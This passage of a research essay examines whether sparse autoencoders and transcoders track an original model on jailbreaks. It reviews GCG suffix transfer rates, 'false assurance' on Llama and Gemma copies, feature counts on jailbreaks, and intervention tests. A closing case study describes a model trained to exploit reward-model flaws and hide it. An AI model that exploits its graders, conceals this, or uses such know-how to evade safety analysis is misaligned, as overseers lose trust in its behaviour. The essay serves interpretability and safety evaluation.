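The most troubling case is Llama 3.3 70B. A search on the copy found suffixes that worked on it for only 5.5 per cent of prompts, which would make the model look fairly safe. But the suffixes from that search made the original give harmful answers to 42.7 per cent of prompts. Even a careful analyst who attacked the copy directly would therefore be falsely reassured on at least 37.2 per cent of prompts.

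The three Gemma models erred in the other direction, with false alarms on at least 7 to 14 per cent of prompts. False alarms don't invalidate a safety proof, but investigating them wastes time.

Some of the apparent reverse transfer, where the copy's suffixes succeed on the original, is not real transfer. With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, the original answered 13.4 per cent of requests harmfully with the copy's suffixes and 29.6 per cent with no suffix, so the suffixes made it safer. With the SAE at layer 35, the suffixes did transfer, drawing harmful answers on 53.2 per cent of requests, well above the rate without a suffix. They also transferred on Llama 3.3 70B, where they roughly doubled the original's rate of harmful answers.

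The copies also behaved differently from the originals on plain harmful requests, so part of the disagreement doesn't come from crafted inputs. Inserting the SAE cut harmful answers from 29.6 to 1.8 per cent on Gemma 2 9B but raised them from 18.8 to 26.1 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the six models, the original's rate of harmful answers was 14.9 percentage points higher than the copy's on plain requests and 41.9 points higher on requests with suffixes optimised on the original. The attack seems to have added about 27 points to the existing gap. These figures don't measure agreement on harmless prompts.

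Longer searches did not close the gap. When GCG ran on the original models for 1,500 steps instead of 500, the success rate of its suffixes on 50 prompts fell from 10 to 4 per cent on the Gemma 2 9B copy, a change of three prompts, and stayed at 34 per cent on the Llama 3.1 8B copy. Refining an attack on the original therefore need not make it work any better on the copy. The researchers take these results as a sign that an attacker can't easily get past the SAE by searching for longer, but these searches targeted the original, and an attacker who knew about the SAE would target the copy.

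In the other direction, suffixes optimised on the Llama copy worked on the original for 24 per cent of the 50 prompts after 500 steps and 64 per cent after 1,500. An analyst who stopped at 500 steps would have badly underestimated how often a search on the Llama copy could find suffixes that work on the original. For Gemma, the increase was from 32 to 38 per cent.

The SAE also made the search harder. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradients at successive steps became more alike (their cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80), and the attack's final loss was 31 per cent higher. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the sparse layer acts as a bottleneck that leaves the attack with fewer useful directions to explore. This helps a defence, but an analyst's search may fail on the copy because the copy is harder to search, and the original may still have jailbreaks that an ordinary search would find.

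### What the headline medians measure

The paper's main result is that median GCG success across the six models fell from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent with the sparse substitute in place. The paper presents these numbers in one table as results of adaptive attacks, in which each version of the model faced suffixes optimised against it, but in a figure caption as results of transferred attacks, in which the version with the substitute faced suffixes optimised against the original.

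The full results support the first description. For BEAST, a second attack that builds suffixes token by token without gradients, the median adaptive rates are 19.35 and 9.7 per cent, exactly as reported. Transferred attacks would give 10.15 per cent on the copies. For GCG, the median adaptive rates are 53.2 and 20.0 per cent, close but not identical to the reported figures, whereas the median transferred rate on the copies is 13.85 per cent.

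The adaptive attacks used different suffixes on the original model and the copy, so a difference in success rates shows which is easier to attack, but not whether they respond alike to the same prompt. Testing faithfulness requires running the same suffix on both.

BEAST adds little to the case for either reading because it is a weak test of the substitute, both as a defence and as a copy of the original model. On the original models, its suffixes succeeded on 20.4 per cent of prompts on average, less than the 30.9 per cent for requests with no suffix.

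### Features shared by different suffixes

Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate single features. Saiyed and colleagues studied which SAE features jailbreak suffixes activate. For each pair of suffixes, they divided the number of strongly active features the two shared by the number strongly active in either. This ratio averaged 0.36, which for two lists of 100 features means about 53 in common. Between suffixes and random text, it averaged 0.09, or about 17 in common. They conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features.

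The feature overlap among GCG suffixes may not help an analyst recognise a jailbreak, because strings of random letters, digits or other characters overlapped with one another nearly as much (0.33 on average). On Gemma 2 9B, both figures were 0.38. On Llama 3.1 8B the suffixes overlapped more than the random strings (0.37 against 0.28), and on Mistral 7B they overlapped slightly less. Two strings produced by the same method tend to share features, whether or not either is an attack. Suffixes made of randomly chosen tokens would have been a better comparison, since GCG also works with tokens.

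### Whether any disturbance would break the attacks

GCG suffixes are brittle, which may explain the gap between the original model and the copy. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), randomly inserting, swapping or overwriting some of their characters makes the suffixes less effective. Saiyed and colleagues mention another defence that adds random noise to the input token vectors, which reduced GCG's success on the Vicuna model from 94 per cent to zero. A suffix may depend on such fine details of one network that any change to the activations ruins it, in which case the SAE's particular errors would have little to do with the gap.

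With an SAE inserted at layer 5, Gemma 2 9B answered 12.2 per cent of plain requests harmfully, but only 0.9 per cent when the requests were followed by suffixes optimised on the original model. A suffix that no longer fits the model seems to act as irrelevant text that makes a harmful answer less likely. Suffixes optimised on one original model and tried on a different one had a median success rate of 8.75 per cent, below the rate for plain requests on every model in the study. When suffixes were tried on an SAE copy of the model they were optimised on, the median was 13.85 per cent. By this measure, inserting one SAE changed a model almost as much as swapping it for a different one, though the result reflects the properties of the suffixes as much as those of the SAE.

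Saiyed and colleagues did not run a control experiment that would separate the two explanations. The control would measure the length of the SAE's error, h − D(E(h)), at every token of an attack, then add a random error of the same length to h instead of the SAE's error. If random errors at layer 5 also reduced success from 77.3 to about 1 per cent, the suffixes would be brittle. If success stayed near 77 per cent, the SAE's errors would be unusually damaging for their size.

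Researchers have tested sparse substitutes on ordinary text. The first such experiment used GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens. It replaced residual stream vectors with either SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The SAE reconstructions changed them about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. This held at every layer, and the gap remained when the replacement affected a single token, so it did not come only from errors adding up across the text. Many reconstructions did far more damage than a random vector, but many did no more.

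Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap but found a mostly mundane reason for it. A purely random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so much of a random error lies in directions that the model hardly uses. For a fairer comparison, they generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the random error. The SAE's errors at layer 6 were about as damaging as these random ones. The match was less consistent at other layers, for reasons they leave open.

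Other work on GPT-2 also suggests that SAE errors are fairly benign on average. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved one activation step by step towards another and recorded where the model's output changed fastest. The fastest change typically came around step 41 when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and around step 52 when the target was random. The reconstructions behaved mostly like real activations, with a small systematic shift.

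But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that larger SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. It also found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and it suggests that the rest may include error that the SAE itself introduces. If jailbreak suffixes are among the inputs that SAEs do badly on, a larger SAE might fail on the same attacks as a smaller one.

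All these comparisons used ordinary text, so they can't replace the missing control on jailbreaks, but they do show how to design it. The random errors should have the shape of real activations, because purely random ones would be too mild. They should also go into the same layer as the SAE. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show why the layer matters in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They made Gemma 2 9B stop refusing either by removing SAE features at one layer or by pushing activations away from a refusal direction. For the same total change to the activations, removing features looked more effective than a push spread over all layers, but less effective than a push at the SAE's layer only.

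The control should also include plain requests, meaning harmful requests without a jailbreak, because random errors do not always make a model safer. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to the activations at every layer of several chat models, and harmful answers to plain requests rose by up to 27 per cent. In five of the six models that Saiyed and colleagues tested, an SAE reduced harmful answers to these requests. Brittleness could therefore explain why suffixes fail on the copies, but not why most copies also gave fewer harmful answers without suffixes.

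The tracking premise is false on these prompts under either explanation, but which one is right affects what to expect from transcoders. If the SAE's errors were unusually damaging, a better-designed substitute might avoid them. If almost any disturbance breaks a GCG suffix, the result is less informative about SAEs, but a full replacement model would probably break the suffix too, since it already departs far from the original on ordinary text.

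### Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

If brittleness explains much of the gap, jailbreaks that do not depend on a finely tuned suffix should produce a smaller gap. Saiyed and colleagues also tested the originals and copies on 1,500 jailbreak prompts from three existing collections, without optimising them on any of the models. The gap was much smaller, and it depended on how they defined a harmful answer.

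| Method of judging | Mean success on originals | Mean success on SAE copies |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard classifier | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 96.0% | 96.9% |

The confidence intervals overlap for all three methods. The averages suggest that a sparse copy matches the original much more closely on jailbreaks of this kind than on optimised suffixes. However, the WildGuard rates would be the same even if the original and the copy had failed on largely different prompts. Comparing the saved answers prompt by prompt would show whether they did, without any new attacks.

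The last row of the table also gives some reason to doubt that the copies refuse more. The HarmBench classifier found fewer harmful answers from the copies, but they used refusal phrases no more often than the originals. They may have given vaguer, less competent or less coherent answers that the classifier did not count as harmful. Nonsense from a copy is a less dangerous failure than a fluent refusal, because an analyst reading it would know that something was wrong.

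Automatic judges can also overcount jailbreaks. Luo and colleagues found that removing many SAE features at once could produce incoherent text that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and a check by human readers supported this. They therefore counted a jailbreak only when the answer was both coherent and unsafe, and checked their main results with a second classifier. In Gemma 2 2B, the two classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A stricter version of the SAE experiment would sort answers into refusals, coherent harmful answers and everything else, and count false assurance only where the copy coherently refuses.

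The Gemma results may also have little to do with refusal. The code released with *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* labels the Llama and Qwen models as instruction-tuned, but not the Gemma and Mistral ones. If those are base models, they had no specific training to refuse, and a "failed" jailbreak may just be a continuation that went off topic. This would fit how often they gave harmful answers to plain requests, up to 52.8 per cent of the time for Gemma 2 27B. If they are the chat versions, they were paired with SAEs fitted on the base models. That mismatch is probably less serious, since *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses the same pairing for Gemma 2 9B and cites evidence that the SAEs carry over well. Either way, the Llama results are the cleaner test of a model's safety training, and on Llama 3.1 8B at least 27 per cent of prompts with the original's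 suffixes still gave false assurance.

### From one SAE to a full set of transcoders

An SAE in the residual stream can do more damage than a single transcoder because any detail the SAE omits is lost to all later layers, whereas a transcoder replaces only one MLP's output. The GPT-2 experiment with random vectors is consistent with this. SAEs that reconstructed only the attention output did about 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as random errors of the same size, well below the figures for the residual stream.

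But a full replacement model has a transcoder at every layer, and their errors can compound. Only a direct test could show whether many small substitutions disturb a jailbreak more than one large one. Researchers could reuse the design of the SAE experiment, replacing one MLP with its transcoder, then several, then all of them, and running the same suffixes at each stage. With matched random errors and prompt-by-prompt results, this would measure false assurance in R itself and how quickly it grows as more MLPs are replaced.

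## Fit and feature use on unfamiliar text

Most unusual prompts come from people rather than from programs that search for failures. People misspell words, write verse, paste in faulty transcripts and put requests inside long fictional scenarios. Many jailbreaks are closer to this kind of text than to an optimised suffix. Judging how much worse a replacement model does on unfamiliar text requires a baseline from ordinary prompts, and published figures for that baseline range from 50 to nearly 99 per cent.

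### Why agreement on ordinary prompts ranges from 50 to 99 per cent

The low figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, whose largest CLT agreed with M on the next token 50 per cent of the time. PLTs and smaller CLTs agreed with M less often.

The high figure comes from Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* They used PLTs to study how four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, manage an assistant's long-term memory. The model extracts facts from a conversation, decides what to do with each fact, and later answers questions from the stored facts. For each model, they took 50 prompts from each of these three stages and counted how often R's most likely next token matched M's. The average was 98.7 per cent (148 of 150 prompts) for the smallest and largest models and 97.3 per cent (146 of 150) for the other two.

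The choice of prompts explains part of the gap between 50 and 98.7 per cent. Each memory prompt follows a template and stops just before the first word of the answer. At the decision stage, the only valid answers are ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, left out the tokens that M predicted with high confidence.

When M is confident, R can distort its probabilities a lot without changing the top token. Suppose M gives its first choice a probability of 90 per cent and its second choice 5 per cent, or odds of 18 to 1. If the transcoders' errors triple the relative odds of the second choice, the first still leads by 6 to 1. But if M had given the two tokens 40 and 35 per cent, the same errors would put the second choice far ahead. Overall agreement therefore depends on the share of hard tokens in the test. If R agreed with M on 99 per cent of easy tokens and 50 per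 cent of hard ones, agreement would be 89 per cent on a test with 20 per cent hard tokens and 60 per cent on a test with 80 per cent hard tokens.

The prompts may be only part of the explanation. Mao and colleagues do not make clear whether the replacement model in this test included error terms, which would make it match M however bad the transcoders were. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* gives figures with and without error terms, using PLTs for Llama-2-7B-chat. The figures are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between the original and replacement models' next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical.

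| Test | Top-token agreement | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, memory prompts | 97.3–98.7% | 0.0004–0.0026 |
| Llama-2, with error terms | 99.2% | 0.0027 |
| Llama-2, with error terms, ten samples | Not reported | 0.0014 |
| Llama-2, without error terms, ten samples | Not reported | 46.96 |

A divergence of 47 would result if M were certain of a token to which R gave a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The Qwen-3 results look much more like the Llama-2 results with error terms. If Mao and colleagues did include error terms, their figures mostly measure small numerical differences, such as rounding, between two versions of the same computation.

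This would also weaken one of their arguments. They found no sign that the smallest Qwen-3 model has a circuit for extracting facts, and they use the 98.7 per cent match to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But if error terms produced the match, such a circuit could be hidden in them. The 50 per cent from Ameisen and colleagues certainly excludes error terms, so it is the safer baseline for R.

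### Misspelled words and feature counts

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (ICML, 2026) argue in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unfamiliar inputs make a language model operate on more concepts at once. Their evidence comes from SAEs on the residual stream, not from transcoders.

For a controlled test, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with practically no misspellings. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. They added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitals, and counted how many different SAE features fired in each text. With a typo in every word, the SAE at layer 6 of 8 used nearly 30 per cent more features than on the clean text. The count rose almost linearly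 with the share of misspelled words.

The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text probably contained many typos. The researchers used an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 and multiple-choice exam questions chosen to avoid ones the model might have memorised. Misspelling 75 per cent of the words raised the feature count by about 10 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent.

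The counting method probably explains some of the increase. In clean text, a word such as "the" may occur ten times and activate similar features each time. If typos turn it into "teh", "hte" and "thw", each version may activate a few features of its own. The number of different features in the whole text then rises, even if no single token has more active features. In Llama, a misspelled word also tends to split into more tokens, which gives the SAE more chances to activate new features. The average number of active features per token (L0) would be a better test of whether the model handles more concepts at once.

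Suresh and colleagues also combined feature use and reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The left-hand term is the SAE's squared error on the activation x, divided by s, the median error on its training data. In the right-hand term, zᵢ is the activation of feature i and pᵢ is how often that feature fired on the training data. A feature that fired half the time adds nothing, because log(1) is zero, while one that fired 1 per cent of the time adds 4.6 times its activation. The score therefore rises when the SAE fits badly or when rare features fire.

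| Text given to the small GPT-2 model | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare raised the score more than typos in half the words did, so a high score indicates unfamiliar text, not harmful text. A monitor that treated high scores as a sign of an attack would raise many false alarms on old plays. The score adds error and feature use together, so these averages don't show how much worse the SAE's fit became.

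### More concepts in the model or gaps in the SAE

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts in the language model itself. This assumes that the SAE approximates the model's representations well even on text unlike its training data. The extra features could instead appear because the SAE lacks the right feature.

Suppose M represents "a misspelled word" with a single direction v, and the SAE has no feature for it because its training text had no typos. If v happens to be an equal mixture of four directions that the SAE does have, all at right angles to one another, then

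v = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c + 0.5d

The SAE can reconstruct v perfectly by activating four features at 0.5 each. M has one concept here, but the feature count is four. The reconstruction error is zero, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the problem.

M's accuracy falls on text with typos, which is good evidence that typos change something in M. The researchers also tried to distinguish corrupted stories from clean ones by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an activation is compared with the training activations and does not involve an SAE. With typos in 80 per cent of words, the corrupted story had the higher distance about 98 per cent of the time, while the energy score ranked it higher 99.9 per cent of the time. So the small model's own activations were clearly abnormal, but an abnormal activation may contain either more concepts than usual or one concept that was absent from the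 SAE's training data.

Retraining the SAE from three random starting points gave nearly the same results, so they weren't an accident of one training run. But all the SAEs were trained on the same typo-free stories and would have lacked the same features. Training an SAE on activations from misspelled stories would be a better test. If the extra features mostly disappeared, the original SAE had been missing features. If they remained, the case that M really uses more concepts would be much stronger.

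Another experiment in the paper gives ambiguous support to the view that the extra features are harmful clutter. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. They then fine-tuned the model to move its SAE features on these transcripts towards their average on the clean passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.45 to 58.33 per cent on the transcripts, but also from 59.97 to 67.88 per cent on the clean passages, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than removing concepts that the transcription errors had introduced.

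The distinction matters for attribution graphs. If M uses more concepts on unfamiliar text, a faithful transcoder should have more active features there. But if the transcoder is combining existing features to approximate a missing one, the graph will show several concepts that M isn't using. The error terms may still be small, so a researcher who checked only their size would have no reason to distrust the graph.

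### Feature counts on successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, most of them elaborate scenarios in ordinary language. An automatic judge counted 4,571 as successful. The researchers picked the 100 SAE features whose activity at the last token of each prompt correlated most strongly with success. On average, 10.2 of these features were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones.

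The researchers chose the features for their association with success, so a difference in this direction is not surprising. They also report that more features were active in total on successful jailbreaks, a result that does not depend on that selection. But a classifier that used only the count of extra features was right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always guessing "failed".

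The comparison also includes no ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks activate more features than ordinary prompts do. The difference between successful and failed jailbreaks has a simpler explanation. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to begin its answer. One prompt asked Llama to play a private detective looking for a famous author's home address, and the original model began a scene with whiskey, cigarettes and rain-soaked streets. After further training, the model replied "I can't assist with that request." Starting a detective scene may well require more concepts than starting a stock refusal. The extra features could then accurately reflect that the model is about to comply, without indicating that the prompt was unfamiliar to it.

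The features seem to carry information about whether the model will refuse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.09 per cent. This is a strong result for a defence, but it doesn't show that the features the model loses are spurious, because pushing a model towards its internal state before a refusal should make it refuse either way.

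### A feature that works on one dataset

Even when a sparse layer has useful features, a researcher may choose the wrong one for unfamiliar text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched SAEs for a chat version of Gemma 2, with about 131,000 features each, for features that show whether the model can answer a question.

They first searched for features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. They then tested the same features on four other kinds of question:

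- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD;
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage;
- equations, some of which contain a variable whose value the prompt doesn't give;
- questions about a person's age, where the person is either a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or somebody the model should not know.

On SQuAD, linear probes trained on the raw activations were about 90 per cent accurate, compared with about 80 per cent for the best single features. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because a probe can adjust a weight for every number in the activation, whereas a single feature has a fixed direction.

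Results for both methods varied widely on the other datasets. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and some did reasonably well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. At layer 20, performance was generally worse.

Some failures occurred even though the SAE had a suitable feature. At layer 20, it had good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single feature. Choosing features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD often made the results considerably worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions were all constructed the same way.

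These datasets differed from the data used to choose the features, but not necessarily from the SAE's training data. If the SAE was trained on broad text, that text would have included equations and mentions of celebrities. The study is therefore better evidence about the labels researchers give features than about how well an SAE reconstructs unfamiliar activations.

The uneven results of the linear probes suggest that part of the problem may lie in the model. Detecting a missing date in a passage, a missing variable in an equation and an unknown name may be three separate abilities. If M has no single representation of answerability, an SAE with a separate feature for each ability would be faithful, and it would be a mistake to call any one of them the "answerability" feature. A "harmful requests" feature that a researcher identified on plain requests could be mislabelled in the same way.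 If M detects harm in fiction or code by other means, the feature could stay inactive on a jailbreak while the transcoder remained accurate.

### Training data and harmful requests

The text used to train a sparse layer also affects which concepts it can represent. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of a small Qwen chat model, using either general text from the Pile or real conversations with chatbots. They then tested how well the SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The SAEs trained on conversations reconstructed it more accurately and with fewer features. General text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so a refusal feature would do little to reduce an SAE's error when training on that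 text.

Heindrich and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bricken and colleagues used classifiers built on SAE features to detect requests about biological weapons. The classifiers were competitive with linear probes but more brittle. Even a difference in format between the data used for the language model, the SAE and the classifier could reduce their accuracy, though the classifiers transferred well to other languages in some settings.

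In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clearer weakness when they trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Classifiers using a small number of SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

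They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activation. These probes did worse on unfamiliar requests as well, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information about harmful intent. M's raw activations contained a signal that worked on unfamiliar requests, unlike in the answerability case, where probes on raw activations were also unreliable.

None of this work tested transcoders. A transcoder may lose less, because a signal for harmful intent already in the residual stream can bypass it unchanged. But if an MLP helps compute that signal, or uses it to prepare a refusal, a transcoder trained mainly on web pages would have had few examples of that computation to learn from.

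### The missing comparison for transcoders

No published study appears to have directly compared the error of transcoders or CLTs on ordinary text with their error on jailbreaks. The jumbled malware request that Ameisen and colleagues describe is a single prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* comes closest to a larger test, using PLTs on 30 pairs of harmless and jailbreak prompts, but it does not report the transcoders' error separately for each kind. The divergence of 46.96 without error terms comes from only ten samples, and nothing indicates how many were jailbreaks.

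That divergence is also a poor guide to how good transcoders would behave. Each transcoder had 4,096 features, the same as the number of dimensions in Llama-2-7B's residual stream. The paper states that every transcoder explained over 98 per cent of the variance in its MLP's output on held-out text, but its table contradicts this. The transcoder at layer 3 explained 21 per cent, with an average of 2.7 active features, and those at layers 5 to 11 explained between 44 and 70 per cent.

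Poor fit may have affected the paper's main finding, which concerns how jailbreaks succeed. For each pair of prompts, the researchers measured path rerouting, which is how much the strongest paths through the attribution graph changed between the harmless prompt and the attack. Rerouting correlated with attack success (0.46) when the graphs covered layers 0 to 5. When the researchers extended the graphs to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.21, which could easily be due to chance with 30 pairs and four successful attacks. The two versions of the measure were almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.06).

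The paper attributes the weaker result to badly fitted transcoders at layer 3 and layers 5 to 10. But the original graphs, which the paper describes as consistently accurate, already included layers 3 and 5. Layer 3 had the worst transcoder of all, and the one at layer 5 explained only 44 per cent of the variance. The original correlation may therefore reflect the transcoders' errors as much as Llama's response to jailbreaks. In 500 further pairs, where the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated topics, the graphs had so little in common that the measure was always zero.

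The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make, because public transcoders exist for several Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 models. Researchers would run M on each prompt and calculate, at every token and layer,

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² / ‖MLP(x)‖²

This is the squared length of the error as a share of the squared length of the MLP's true output.

Choosing what to compare the jailbreaks with is harder. Chat models wrap each request in special formatting, which may be unfamiliar to a transcoder trained on web pages. If the error were 10 per cent on web text, 20 per cent on harmless chat requests and 21 per cent on jailbreaks, nearly all of the increase would come from the chat format. The test should include harmless requests in the same format, plain harmful requests, and harmless fiction of the same length as the jailbreaks. It should report the error on the worst tokens as well as the average, because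 a jailbreak may depend on a few words in a prompt of several hundred.

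## Intervening on the original model to test a traced mechanism

A transcoder could have a small error on a jailbreak even if its features don't match the steps in M's computation. To check whether they match, researchers intervene on M itself and compare the effects with the attribution graph.

### Changing a step and predicting the result

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this test in a series of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a CLT of 30 million features. In the simplest case, Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state and then the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There was also a direct path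 from Dallas to "Austin". The test went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers traced the graph in the local replacement model and grouped features with similar roles, such as all the Texas features. They fixed the groups before seeing any test results.
2. They derived a prediction. If the two-step path matters, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but hardly affect the features for naming a capital.
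3. They ran M on the prompt and adjusted its MLP outputs by the amount that the changed features would contribute. For example, if a feature's activation goes from 4 to −4, each MLP output it writes to changes by −8 times its decoder vector for that layer. They held the adjusted outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, the intervention layer.
4. They let M's own MLPs compute the remaining layers, and compared the resulting features and answer with the prediction.

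The main predictions held. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, barely changed the features for naming a capital, and led Haiku to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features found on a prompt about Oakland led Haiku to answer "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence of mechanism than matching outputs. A replacement model that had memorised the whole sentence would also match the original model's answer, "Austin", but there would be no reason to expect "Sacramento" after the swap. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library for running the same kind of test on open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

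Some effects in such an experiment are almost bound to agree with the graph. If a researcher suppresses feature A, the input to a later feature B changes in proportion to the fixed weight between them. That result depends only on the transcoder's encoder and decoder, so it would occur even if M never used either feature. Ameisen and colleagues say experiments with frozen attention are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects like this one. The real test is whether the change in B affects a third feature, C, and the answer, because M's own layers compute those later effects. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in M's answer, which are easy to interpret and do not depend on how the transcoder encodes M's activations.

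### How well the graphs predict effects in M

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how often such predictions hold across whole graphs. They calculated each feature's influence on every later feature by multiplying the shares of input along each path and adding the products. If B gets half its input from A, and C gets 40 per cent of its input from B and 10 per cent directly from A, then A's influence on C is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. They then took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off every feature one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed in M.

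The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. Influence was also a better predictor of how much M's output would change than a feature's activation or its direct connection to the output. This is good evidence that the graphs pick out connections that matter in M. But the calculation ignores signs, so a high correlation doesn't show that the graphs correctly predict whether a feature will rise or fall. The calculation also includes the nearly forced direct effects, and the correlation for knock-on effects alone may be lower.

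A second experiment tested the whole local replacement model. The researchers made the same change to it and to M at a single token, then compared the effects at each later layer. They tried changes in random directions, changes along a feature's encoder vector, and changes to an earlier feature, and they consider the last type the most realistic. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

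A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If both effects have length 1, the squared distance between them is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The difference in direction could therefore account for all of the error at that point. Farther from the change, the directions of the effects diverged gradually, but the errors in their size grew so large that Ameisen and colleagues call them catastrophic. They suspect that normalisation is responsible, because M rescales its residual stream after a change while the local replacement model keeps the recorded scale.

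Suppose a graph correctly shows that a jailbreak weakens the features that promote refusal, but gets the size of the effect wrong. We can't tell from the graph whether M will comply, because that depends on whether those features weaken enough for another answer to overtake the refusal.

CLTs with more features reconstructed the MLPs better, but their predictions of intervention effects were slightly less accurate in direction and clearly less accurate in size. PLTs produced broadly similar cosine similarities. So training a bigger replacement model until its outputs match more closely, the usual way to improve one, does not seem to make its mechanism more faithful.

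Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies are coarse. They usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tried different intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect, which gives a proposed mechanism several chances to pass. Setting features to zero often changed the answer too little, so they had to use negative values.

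In their addition example, the graph predicted which part of the answer would change but not what it would change to. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which kept the approximate size and changed the last digit. Haiku may have gotten the 8 by adding 9 to itself, but then suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku answered 91 instead.

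The researchers write that they would ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement. They report no separate figures for jailbreaks.

### Features that work outside their training text

One case study offers some encouragement about unfamiliar inputs. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to hide this behavior. For example, the graders supposedly gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The CLT for this model was trained on documents describing these flaws and on other pretraining text, but not on conversations between a user and an assistant.

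A CLT feature for the flaws nevertheless fired on all 100 short prompts in the conversation format, but on only one when the researchers removed the formatting. Suppressing this feature and related ones in the original model reduced the probability of an unrequested extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. In a conversation about law schools, 42 per cent of sampled endings told the user to call the emergency services about crimes and 56 per cent encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the features cut these shares to 6 per cent and zero respectively.

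These features were learned without conversation data, yet they affected the model in conversations as the graphs predicted. This suggests that a transcoder can still be useful outside its training distribution. But the conversations were ordinary requests, and the result concerns a few features, not the accuracy of the whole CLT. CLTs trained only on pretraining text look less promising for jailbreaks, because Lindsey and colleagues also found that they had very few refusal features.

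### A jailbreak traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

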